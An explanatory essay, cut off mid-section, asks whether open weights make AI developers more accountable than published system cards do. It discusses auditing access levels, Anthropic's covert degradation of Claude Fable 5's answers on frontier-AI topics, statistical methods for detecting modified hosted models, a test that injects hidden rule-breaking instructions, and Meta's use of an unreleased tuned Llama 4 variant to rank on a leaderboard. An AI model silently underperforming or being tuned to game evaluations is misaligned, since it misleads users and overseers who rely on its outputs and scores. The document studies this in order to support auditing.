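# Do open weights make AI developers more accountable than descriptions of closed models do?

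## The argument, the counterargument and the kinds of access

Some developers of large AI models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and examine how it works. Others keep the weights on their own servers, sell the model as a service and publish documents about how it behaves. Supporters of open weights often argue that publishing them keeps developers honest, because a company would find it hard to misdescribe a model that thousands of strangers have on their own machines. Sceptics answer that a company misleads people when it gains by doing so, and that publishing the weights doesn't change what it gains.

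### Weights and descriptions

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of calculations to produce a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The weights are the multipliers in those calculations. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them to improve the model's predictions on an enormous quantity of text. A leading model has billions or even trillions of weights, and nobody sets any of them by hand. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, record its intermediate results (the activations) and calculate how a small change in the input would change the output (a gradient). They can also continue the training on their own examples (fine-tuning).

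The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, distinguishes seven levels of access, from secrecy to full release. At the closed end is a model that nobody outside the company can use. Next come models that people reach through a single app, then models that programmers can query from their own software, and then models that customers can fine-tune on the developer's servers. All of these are closed, since the weights never leave the company. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call such models open source, but the developer has usually kept back the training data and the training code. A fully open model includes both, along with documentation.

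A closed provider gives the public a description of its model instead of the weights. The main description is the system card, a report on a new model's abilities, the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Many developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that issued or updated one in 2025. The developer runs most of the tests in a system card, chooses which results to publish and writes the text. Open-weight developers write such documents too, but their readers can check them against the model.

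### What accountability requires

In ordinary political talk, "accountable" is little more than praise. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning that scholars of public administration have used widely since. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor answers to. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, the forum can question the actor and demand an explanation, and the actor may face consequences after the forum reaches a judgement. For example, a minister reports to parliament, and its members cross-examine her and can force her to resign.

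Bovens counts bad publicity as well as legal penalties among the consequences. He gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose career and public image collapsed after allegations of nepotism. The forum doesn't have to punish anyone, but it must be able to. Without that possibility, he argues, the actor is only volunteering information.

This is why he refuses to treat transparency as accountability. Open records help a forum question a developer, but they do not create the forum or oblige anyone to answer. Suppose a developer publishes its model's weights and a doctoral student finds that the model leaks private data. The developer can ignore her without consequence unless a regulator, a court, a large customer or many newspapers take up the finding.

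Weights do not fully supply even the information part of accountability. For Bovens, an actor has to give an account of its *conduct*, but a file of weights is a product, with no record of what the developer knew before release, which warnings it received or why it went ahead. A system card is closer to an account in his sense because the developer explains in it what it did, though the reader has to take that explanation on trust.

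The forum matters as much as the information. Bovens, writing about public bodies in the European Union, lists as forums elected representatives, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and finally the citizens, clients and interest groups with a stake in what an agency does. He has doubts about that last group, which often has no clear membership and no power to judge or punish. An AI developer has rough counterparts to all of these, plus investors. Advocates of open weights usually have "the community" in mind as the forum, and it belongs to the group Bovens doubted.

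Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, a quality people admire in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism by which somebody can hold the organisation to account. Publishing weights may well be a sign of the virtue, but the question here is whether it also puts the mechanism into operation.

### Three kinds of access

How much an outsider can check depends on the access the developer gives them. The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The table summarizes their scheme.

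| Access | What the outsider gets | What the outsider can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for inputs of the outsider's choice | Scores on test questions; whether a given prompt or attack produces a bad answer | Why the answer came out as it did; failures that no tester has happened to trigger |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | All of the above, plus attacks computed from gradients, internal representations, and abilities that safety training has only suppressed | The training data; the developer's own findings and reasons |
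| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | How the developer built and tested the model; where a flaw came from; what the developer did about it | How the finished model behaves, unless the outsider can also query it |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between the top two rows with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, she can try many conversations and look for a slant, but if she finds none, she has learned only about those conversations. With white-box access, she can train a simple classifier on the model's activations and see whether it can distinguish the two kinds of user. If it cannot, the model probably does not represent the difference, which is much better evidence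 that its answers will not depend on the user's politics.

The example makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Bengio and colleagues warn that techniques for reading a model's internals rely on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly. Experiments such as AuditBench, in which auditors search models for hidden behaviour, can test how much white-box tools help auditors in practice.

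Others rate black-box access more highly. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. They point out that the same training data or training procedure can yield many different models, so studying either one leaves an auditor uncertain about the model on sale, while black-box access lets the auditor test that model directly. For that reason they treat black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit, and often a good option, since it is cheap and reveals no trade secrets.

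Cen and Alur also describe the limits of query access, and these apply to weights too. Neither queries nor weights reveal what developers intended, and much of American law depends on intent. One of their examples is Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, the company set its ranking formula to count an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a "like". This promoted emotional posts, and Facebook's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have asked about the five-to-one ratio much earlier.

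Publishing weights therefore gives everyone white-box access but does not give anyone outside-the-box access. A closed provider can give chosen auditors either kind without publishing anything, by letting them run white-box tests on its own servers or by showing them its records.

### The argument

Put step by step, the case for open weights as a source of accountability runs like this:

1. A closed provider has reasons to make its model look better than it is.
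2. Outsiders cannot test the provider's account.
3. Published weights let outsiders test a developer's account.
4. So a developer that publishes weights is more accountable than one that only describes its model.

The claim about motive is easy to support. Bengio and colleagues describe a market in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, and developers know things about their training data and internal tests that nobody else does. Casper and colleagues add that deeper access could expose weak performance or poor risk management and lead to legal liability, so developers have "strong incentives" to limit auditors' access unless the law requires otherwise. They cite Google's 2021 claim, made while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source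 code. This doesn't show that any particular provider has lied, but it does mean that a system card comes from a company with a stake in how its model is judged.

Outsiders can test some of what a developer says about a closed model. Millions of people query these models every day, and if a provider claims that its model always refuses some request, one transcript is enough to refute it. But people who can only query a model cannot confirm that something is absent, such as a hidden behaviour or a dormant ability to help with a weapon. They also cannot separate the model from the product around it, so when a harmful question is refused, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that would be easy to remove. And a developer that knows which tests outsiders use can adjust the model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. The premise that outsiders cannot test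 the developer's account therefore holds only for some claims, but these include several of the ones that matter most for safety.

Published weights give outsiders a fixed object to test. Two laboratories that disagree can run the same test on the same file, and the developer cannot quietly change it in between. Bengio and colleagues judge that open release makes it more likely that somebody finds a harmful flaw, "though this is not guaranteed". But these tests cover only the model, and most people use a deployed system, in which the developer has added instructions, filters and perhaps a router that sends different questions to different models. A description of that service can therefore be false even if the description of the weights is true.

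The conclusion does not follow from the three premises, even if all of them are true. They establish that outsiders could catch a developer in a false statement about its model, but accountability also requires someone with power over the developer to take up the finding and press for an answer. Advocates tend to assume this step, although it is central to the definition of accountability.

### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

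The most prominent recent statement of the argument is an open letter of July 24, 2026, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, prompted the letter, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories feared that Washington would respond to the release by restricting open weights. Nvidia's copy lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, and many of them have a commercial stake in the spread of open models. By August 2 there were 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the signatories, though both keep their leading models closed.

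Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper AI, more competition and customers who are not locked in to one supplier. In the short passage that bears on accountability, the signatories write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas a broad community of researchers can examine open ones, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

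Of the four steps above, the letter includes the claims about testing but omits the one about motive, which is perhaps unsurprising given that closed providers later signed it. The signatories also do not use the word "accountability". They promise that more people will look, but do not say who would have to answer for what those people find.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but he worried about misuse, because it is hard to put guardrails on a released model, monitor its use or withdraw it. He doubted that openness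 necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In Bovens's terms, compulsory testing provides an examiner whom the developer cannot ignore, which publication does not. But Amodei did not specify what access the examiners would have, and a black-box test would leave them with the blind spots already described. Amodei, speaking for the main closed provider in the dispute, also did not directly answer the letter's charge that closed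 models fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, which is the point that matters most for accountability.

### How far the comparison with software goes

The signatories argue that open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and that the same may be true of AI. Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers, is the standard example.

In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) found the comparison with open-source software partly right. The programmers' saying that many eyes make all bugs shallow applies to open-weight models up to a point. Thousands of people can attack an open-weight model, look for bias in its answers and publish their results without knowing how the developer made it. Outside experts cannot independently verify the safety of a closed model, so they must "trust the company's word".

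The comparison with open-source software weakens once somebody has found a fault. A programmer who discovers a security hole in such software can usually read the code, find the cause and propose a fix. But a model spreads what it has learned across vast numbers of weights, and researchers often cannot say which ones produce a given behaviour. Nobel and colleagues mention chatbots' frequent use of the word "delve". It may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, but outsiders with just the weights can only make an educated guess.

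Flaws in open-weight models are also harder to repair. Outsiders can adjust a model by fine-tuning it, but to rebuild it they would need the training data and a great deal of money. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and project that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at about 3.5 times a year. So a business that finds a deep flaw in an open-weight model may have to ask the developer for a fix, much as a closed provider's customer would. If the developer issues one, it cannot make anybody install it, whereas a closed provider can update every user at once.

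Users of open-weight models also have less leverage over developers than users of open-source software have over maintainers. If users of open-source software lose faith in the people who run a project, they can copy the code and continue without them, which programmers call a fork. That threat disciplines maintainers. Users of an open-weight model can switch to a rival's model, or keep and modify their copy, but they cannot build its successor. Nobel and colleagues argue that by withholding Llama's training data, Meta kept a monopoly on Llama's future versions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission before using the model. The record of open-source software is good evidence that outsiders will find faults in open-weight models, but much weaker evidence that they can make a developer answer for those faults.

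### The counterargument

A critic can accept nearly all of this argument and still disagree about what is to blame. To mislead the public about a model, a developer needs a motive and a means. Shareholders who want a return may supply the motive, and closed access may supply the means, because the public cannot inspect the weights. But a developer can have shareholders without closed access, or the reverse. A listed company can publish weights, as Meta did with Llama, and a charity could keep its weights private.

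A laboratory with no shareholders may still want to impress donors, please a government or win a scientific race, and any of these is a reason to overstate results. A developer that publishes weights can still conceal much about its training data, its unpublished tests and the product it builds around the model. On this view, people who say they distrust closed providers because of secrecy may be reacting to the profit motive instead.

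Defenders of open weights can reply that separating motive from means weakens their argument less than it appears to. If deception requires both, removing either one prevents it, and outsiders can verify that a file is available for download far more easily than they can verify a company's intentions. A closed developer with entirely well-intentioned owners would still be asking outsiders to trust it. But the reply holds only to the extent that published weights remove the means to deceive, and they do not remove the means to deceive about training or deployment.

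Closed weights and commercial ownership tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate by looking at the industry as a whole. Investors who want a return have a reason to keep weights private, since the company can then charge for every query. A general impression that closed providers are less candid would fit either explanation. Separating the two requires comparing developers that differ in only one of them. If access matters more, outsiders should be catching open-weight developers, whoever owns them, in misstatements that a closed provider would have got away with, and those developers should then have to explain themselves. If ownership matters more, commercial developers should go on misleading people about whatever the weights do not show, even after publishing them. Both may matter less than whether a regulator, court or large customer can insist on an answer.

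## Claude Fable 5: a closed provider's hidden limits on its model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public, with a 319-page system card. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use, but Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 for dangerous subjects. If a classifier (a separate program that screens requests) detected a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

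One safeguard made Fable give deliberately worse answers, without notifying the user, to requests about developing frontier models, such as how to build the software that spreads training across many computers or how to design AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the safeguard "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

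Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the user's text, or adds instructions to it, before it reaches the model. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the provider adds to the model's activations to push its answers in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning typically produces a small set of extra weights that the provider can attach to the main model. A provider can apply any of these methods to some requests and not others.

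Criticism began within hours of the release, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic soon told the magazine that it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On June 11 the company published a revised card. Under the new policy, flagged requests in Anthropic's apps go to Opus 4.8, and the user learns which model answered. Programmers who use the model through their own software get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have arranged for another model to answer instead.

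### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' objections

Anthropic gave separate reasons for limiting the answers and for hiding the limits. In its *System Card* (2026), the company said it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most willing to break them.

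Anthropic later explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly, the company said, which would catch fewer harmless requests and let it release the model sooner.

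*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the blogger thezvi, describes a drawback of visible limits. Each notice shows someone trying to evade them which wording triggered the classifier, so they can keep rephrasing until the notices stop, and the provider has to block a wider range of requests to compensate. The blogger still thought hidden limits were a serious mistake, because they spread suspicion far beyond the requests they affect. In the blogger's view, making people wonder whether Claude is sabotaging them on 3% of queries does more damage than openly downgrading 0.3% of queries.

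Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, found the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but consistent, and could accept them. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why Anthropic had not used the same kind of classifier for AI research. The difference made the limits on AI research look to him like a way to protect the company's lead, and he wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field.

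Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman noted that these critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and that the company had confidentially filed for a share listing just over a week before the release.

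Anthropic's argument about probing is plausible but applies to nearly every safeguard. The company had accepted the drawbacks of visible limits for biology and cybersecurity, where someone who evaded them could do at least as much harm. Its apology addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, since Anthropic kept the restriction and continued to use the model itself.

### How the public found out

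People learned of the limits from a paragraph in the card, not from testing the model. Jonathon Ready drew attention to the paragraph, Willison linked to his article on June 10, and other researchers discussed it. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out, users might have noticed some disappointing answers about training software, but they would have had little reason to suspect a policy.

This is evidence that descriptions can help make developers accountable. Anthropic informed the public, the public demanded an explanation, and the company changed its conduct within about two days, without releasing any weights. The forum was the loose group of customers, experts and commentators whose power Bovens doubted. It was effective here, probably because many of the critics were also customers whose good opinion mattered to the company.

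But all of this depended on a voluntary admission. A provider that saw the outcry could decide it is safer to disclose less next time, unless the law requires it to be candid. Anthropic also conceded fairly little. Willison had hoped it would drop this category of refusals entirely, and Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

### The odds of finding the limits by testing

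Suppose Anthropic had said nothing, and a tester had sent Fable requests drawn at random from its ordinary traffic. If a share *p* of requests is affected, the chance of getting at least one affected answer in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.0003, a hundred requests give a 3% chance and a thousand give 26%. The tester needs about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance, and these would produce three affected answers on average.

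Targeted requests are much more likely to trigger the limits, because the affected traffic came from a small share of organizations. If those organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, 0.03% of all traffic coming from 0.1% of organizations would mean that about 30% of their requests were affected. They probably sent more than average, which would lower that figure, but it would still be far above 0.03%. A tester who imitated them by asking only about training pipelines and chip design would need very few requests to trigger the limits.

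| Share of the tester's requests affected | Requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (random traffic) | 9,985 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 30% | 9 |

A tester could receive a deliberately weakened answer from Fable without recognising it. Fable's answers didn't indicate when they had been limited, and a weakened answer looks like any other mediocre one. To recognise it, the tester has to know how well the model would have done without the limits.

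Suppose, as a made-up example, that the unaltered model solves 80% of a certain kind of programming task and the limits reduce this to 60%. If every test task triggers the limits, a tester who runs about 80 tasks on each version has a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With random requests, the average success rate would fall by only 0.006 percentage points, and the tester would need roughly 700 million requests on each version to have the same chance.

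Both calculations assume that the tester can compare the model with an unaltered version, and almost nobody outside Anthropic had one for Fable. Partners with access to Mythos 5, which has the same weights, came closest, but only if Anthropic had not applied the hidden limits there too. Anyone else could compare Fable's answers about AI training with its answers on other subjects or with answers from another company's model, but a poor result might mean only that the subject was hard or that Fable had never been good at it.

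Ordinary users can't be relied on to notice such changes either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, more than 500 times the share that Anthropic gave for Fable's hidden limits.

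### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Researchers can get the unaltered version of an open-weight model, and they have built tests that compare hosted models against it. These tests usually aim to catch a hosting company that charges for one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so even the same model will answer a question differently the second time. A tester therefore has to compare the pattern of the hosted model's answers with the pattern from her own copy, instead of checking whether single answers match.

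Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this by ranking answers. They send a question to the service once and to their own copy of the model 100 times. They score every answer by how high its words rank in their copy's list of likely next words, and find where the service's answer falls among the other 100. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over many questions the positions spread out evenly. If the service runs something else, the positions bunch together, which a standard statistical test can measure.

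One of their experiments resembles the prompt modification that Anthropic described. They added hidden instructions meant to make a model break its own rules, and varied the share of requests that received them from 0% to 100%. Averaged over that range, a test with 100 questions detected the change 86% to 90% of the time. The test was much worse at detecting compressed models, whose weights the host has rounded to save money. On average, it detected rounding to 4 bits per weight 39% to 64% of the time, and it mostly missed the milder 8-bit rounding.

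Zhu and colleagues also tested commercial hosts. Two companies' versions of a small Llama model differed from the reference in more than 95% of trials. The researchers could not determine why from the test, because a harmless difference in settings could produce the same result as switching to a cheaper model. A dishonest host could try to recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so the researchers used ordinary user questions and asked each one once. They did not test the method against a host that knew exactly how it worked.

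More recent work deals better with innocent differences. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start by measuring how surprising each answer is to the reference model. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference gave it. For a whole answer, they calculate

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

so that a z above 3 marks an answer the reference would rarely produce. Hosts legitimately use different settings, above all for "temperature", which controls how adventurous a model's word choices are. Such settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual odd ones. The researchers therefore find the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero, and count the answers that still score above 3. They raise an alarm when the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce.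 In their main experiments the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

In simulated audits of 26 honest hosted services, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any service. When a different model supplied 10% of the answers, 200 requests were enough to catch it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and each audit cost less than 16 cents in query charges. At 5%, the results were much more mixed. In one case, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from its developer's own platform and giving long answers. The audits caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers.

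These are good results for catching a host that cheats on a tenth of its traffic, but Fable's hidden limits affected a share more than 300 times smaller. A batch of 400 random requests would have an 89% chance of containing no affected answers. A much larger batch would contain a few, but they would be hard to distinguish from the many odd answers that arose by chance. Even with Fable's weights, an outsider sampling random traffic would probably have missed the limits.

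Weights would have helped with targeted testing. A suspicious researcher could have put the same hundred questions about training software to the hosted Fable and to her own copy, then compared the scores. This is the easy version of the example above, with about 80 tasks on each side, and it requires no knowledge of Anthropic's traffic. She would still have needed a reason to suspect that particular subject.

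### Comparing a service with its own past

A tester without a reference copy can still record how a service behaves today and check later whether it has changed, even if the model is closed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent services a single letter, "x", and recorded the probabilities returned for the first word fragment of the answer. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so they compared averages. In laboratory trials, they could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year for each service, compared with $146 or more for earlier methods.

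They watched 189 services for over four months and found dozens of likely changes, but the method works only where a provider returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, 23% of the reachable services did. The 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removes that requirement by using prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. With the temperature at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two, and even a tiny change to the weights can make it favor one. The researchers tested the approach on 131 services and found such prompts easily on most of them.

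Neither method would have detected the limits on Fable. The limits were in place from the first day, so there was no earlier, unrestricted version to compare against. They also applied only to certain subjects, so a test that sends the letter "x" would never have triggered them. Change detection works well for detecting that a provider has replaced or retrained a whole model, but it cannot reveal a selective policy unless the test prompts happen to fall under it.

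### What outsiders can check about the reversal

Anyone with an account can check part of Anthropic's promise by asking Fable about distributed training and seeing whether a notice appears. Because the limits are now visible, customers can also count how often they apply in their own work. In the revised card, Anthropic reported that safety refusals caused a switch from Fable to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks. That figure covers all the safeguards together.

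Outsiders cannot check that the hidden limits are gone. A request that produces no notice may have received Fable's best answer or a secretly weakened one, and outsiders lack the reference copy they would need to tell which. They cannot check the original figure of 0.03% either. The blogger thezvi saw many people on Twitter insist that the true rate must have been higher, but only Anthropic has the traffic records. Counting the new notices would not establish the original rate, because Anthropic says a visible safeguard has to apply more broadly than a hidden one.

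Outsiders also had very little time to compare Fable before and after the change. On June 12, the day after the revised card came out, Anthropic disabled the model for all customers because of a US export control directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers got it back on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anyone who had saved Fable's answers from the first days could ask the same questions again in July, but an improvement might have come from another update.

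In the revised card's section on the model's welfare, Anthropic kept a short account of the hidden version, which it describes as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way that looked like distress, and Anthropic reports that it fixed this before launch. The company notes in the changelog that it replaced the original description, but the section on safeguards no longer contains the 0.03% estimate. Readers who want the original wording have to rely on copies that other people made before the change.

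An auditor with outside-the-box access could settle most of these questions by inspecting the serving software and the logs.

### The same limits on an open-weight developer's service

A developer that publishes weights usually also runs its own app and sells access to the model. On those services, it can use all three of Anthropic's methods without changing the published weights: adding instructions to some requests, steering the activations, and attaching extra weights. The app's users would see no more of this than Fable's users did.

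Small undocumented differences of this kind already exist. Mei and colleagues found that the developer of Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, applied a setting on its own service that makes the model less likely to repeat words. The setting is harmless, but their test wrongly flagged the developer's service in up to 27% of audits until they allowed for such settings. Another company openly documented that its service added instructions to users' requests, and the test flagged that service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A statistical test can detect that a service differs from the published file, but someone still has to find out whether the difference is harmless.

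Customers of an open-weight developer have a remedy that Fable's users lacked. If they distrust the official service, they can run the model themselves or pay another host to do it, which removes any limits that exist only on the developer's servers. But a developer can also train a limit into the weights before release, and switching hosts doesn't remove it. As thezvi pointed out, makers of open models also suppress some answers in ways users cannot see. A trained-in limit would also be in the reference copy, so the hosted service would match that copy and pass every test described here.

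## Llama 4: the released weights and the version Meta had ranked

A developer can also publish one model and advertise the score of another. Meta did this on April 5, 2025, when it released the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. It advertised Maverick with a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote, but a different version of Maverick, which Meta had not released, earned that score. Because Meta is a listed company that published its weights, the case helps to distinguish the effects of commercial ownership from those of closed access.

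### How LMArena turns votes into scores

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. A plain count of wins would favour models that had met weak opponents, so LMArena fits a score for every model to all the votes together, using a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that one model beats another then depends only on the gap between their scores:

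P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. People often call this score an Elo score, after the chess rating it resembles.

Votes measure what people like, which isn't always correct or useful. LMArena analysts Chen, Chiang and colleagues found in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that longer answers tended to win and that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. A developer can therefore raise its score by training a model to be long-winded and cheerful. It has good reason to try, because people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores, according to Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025).

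### What Meta disclosed

Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credits the score of 1417 in one line to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. Elsewhere in its materials, Meta described this version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), which credits TechCrunch with the first report. The name on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was another hint. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta did not mention that the score did not apply to the free model. Two bullet points below the score, the announcement invited readers to download Maverick, and many would have assumed they were getting the model that had earned it. Willison, who follows new models closely, told The Verge that the second-place ranking had impressed him and that he was kicking himself for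 not reading the small print.

Outsiders thus learned of the substitution from Meta's own statements, much as they learned of Fable's hidden limits from Anthropic's. They didn't need the weights to learn that there were two versions, but they needed access to the released version to find out how much the difference mattered.

### What the released weights added

Testers soon reported that Maverick did noticeably worse on other platforms than on LMArena, even with the instructions Meta recommended. Users also missed the expressive, emoji-filled style of the experimental version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena then published the questions, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and added the released version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported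 that the released version ranked 32nd by April 12.

The fall of thirty places makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder cautioned that the differences between models' scores were often marginal, and that even older systems such as Qwen 2.5 ranked above widely used Claude models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts the released version 15th of the 101 models then tracked on a broader index of test results. Style accounts for some of the experimental version's lead, since that version dropped from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted its scores for length and formatting.

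Nobody outside Meta could examine the weights of the experimental version. "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on," Willison complained. Outsiders were comparing the released model, which they could run, with transcripts from the experimental version. They could show that the two behaved differently, but not how Meta had tuned the experimental version.

Much of the checking would also have been possible without any weights. LMArena routinely ranks closed models by sending questions to their developers' services, and other testers do the same. The website Fiction.live, for example, tests how well models understand long stories. Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens (word fragments) of text at once, but at just 120,000 tokens Scout scored 15.6% on this test and Maverick scored 28.1%. Fiction.live ran the same test on the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro without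 needing Google's weights, and it scored 90.6%.

### Meta's explanations

Meta first defended the ranked version as an experiment. A spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company tries "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". She said Meta looked forward to seeing what developers would build with the released version, but didn't explain why it had advertised the score of a model that developers couldn't get.

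Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said the results were uneven because the companies hosting the model needed time to set it up properly. This explanation is available mainly to open-weight developers, since a closed provider usually has far more control over how its model runs. It was somewhat plausible. The testing firm Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers in a format it had previously marked wrong, though Maverick gained only one point. But a faulty set-up could not explain why the ranked version had a different style, because Meta had already said that version was a different model.

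At the end of April, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Meta's chief executive that Maverick was now 35th. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He blamed the benchmarks, calling many of them easy to game. He told people to be careful with the test and said Meta would go by what users of its own products valued. He did not mention that Meta had used the tuned version's score to promote Llama 4. He later praised open source for giving a company a community that can "poke holes in your stuff", as that community had just done with Llama 4.

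Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was more direct when he left the company. He told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, which quotes the interview. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta's AI operation, so he was not a neutral witness. But his account fits what Zuckerberg had already conceded about the Arena, and it suggests that Meta also chose its models to suit other tests. This claim had to come from an insider because the weights of the released Maverick contain no record of which version produced which published score.

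### Private testing by open and closed developers

Before a release, developers can test anonymous versions of a model on LMArena, see how each one scores and decide which to publish. LMArena (2025) reports that it had evaluated more than 400 models by April of that year, and that more than 300 of the evaluations took place before release.

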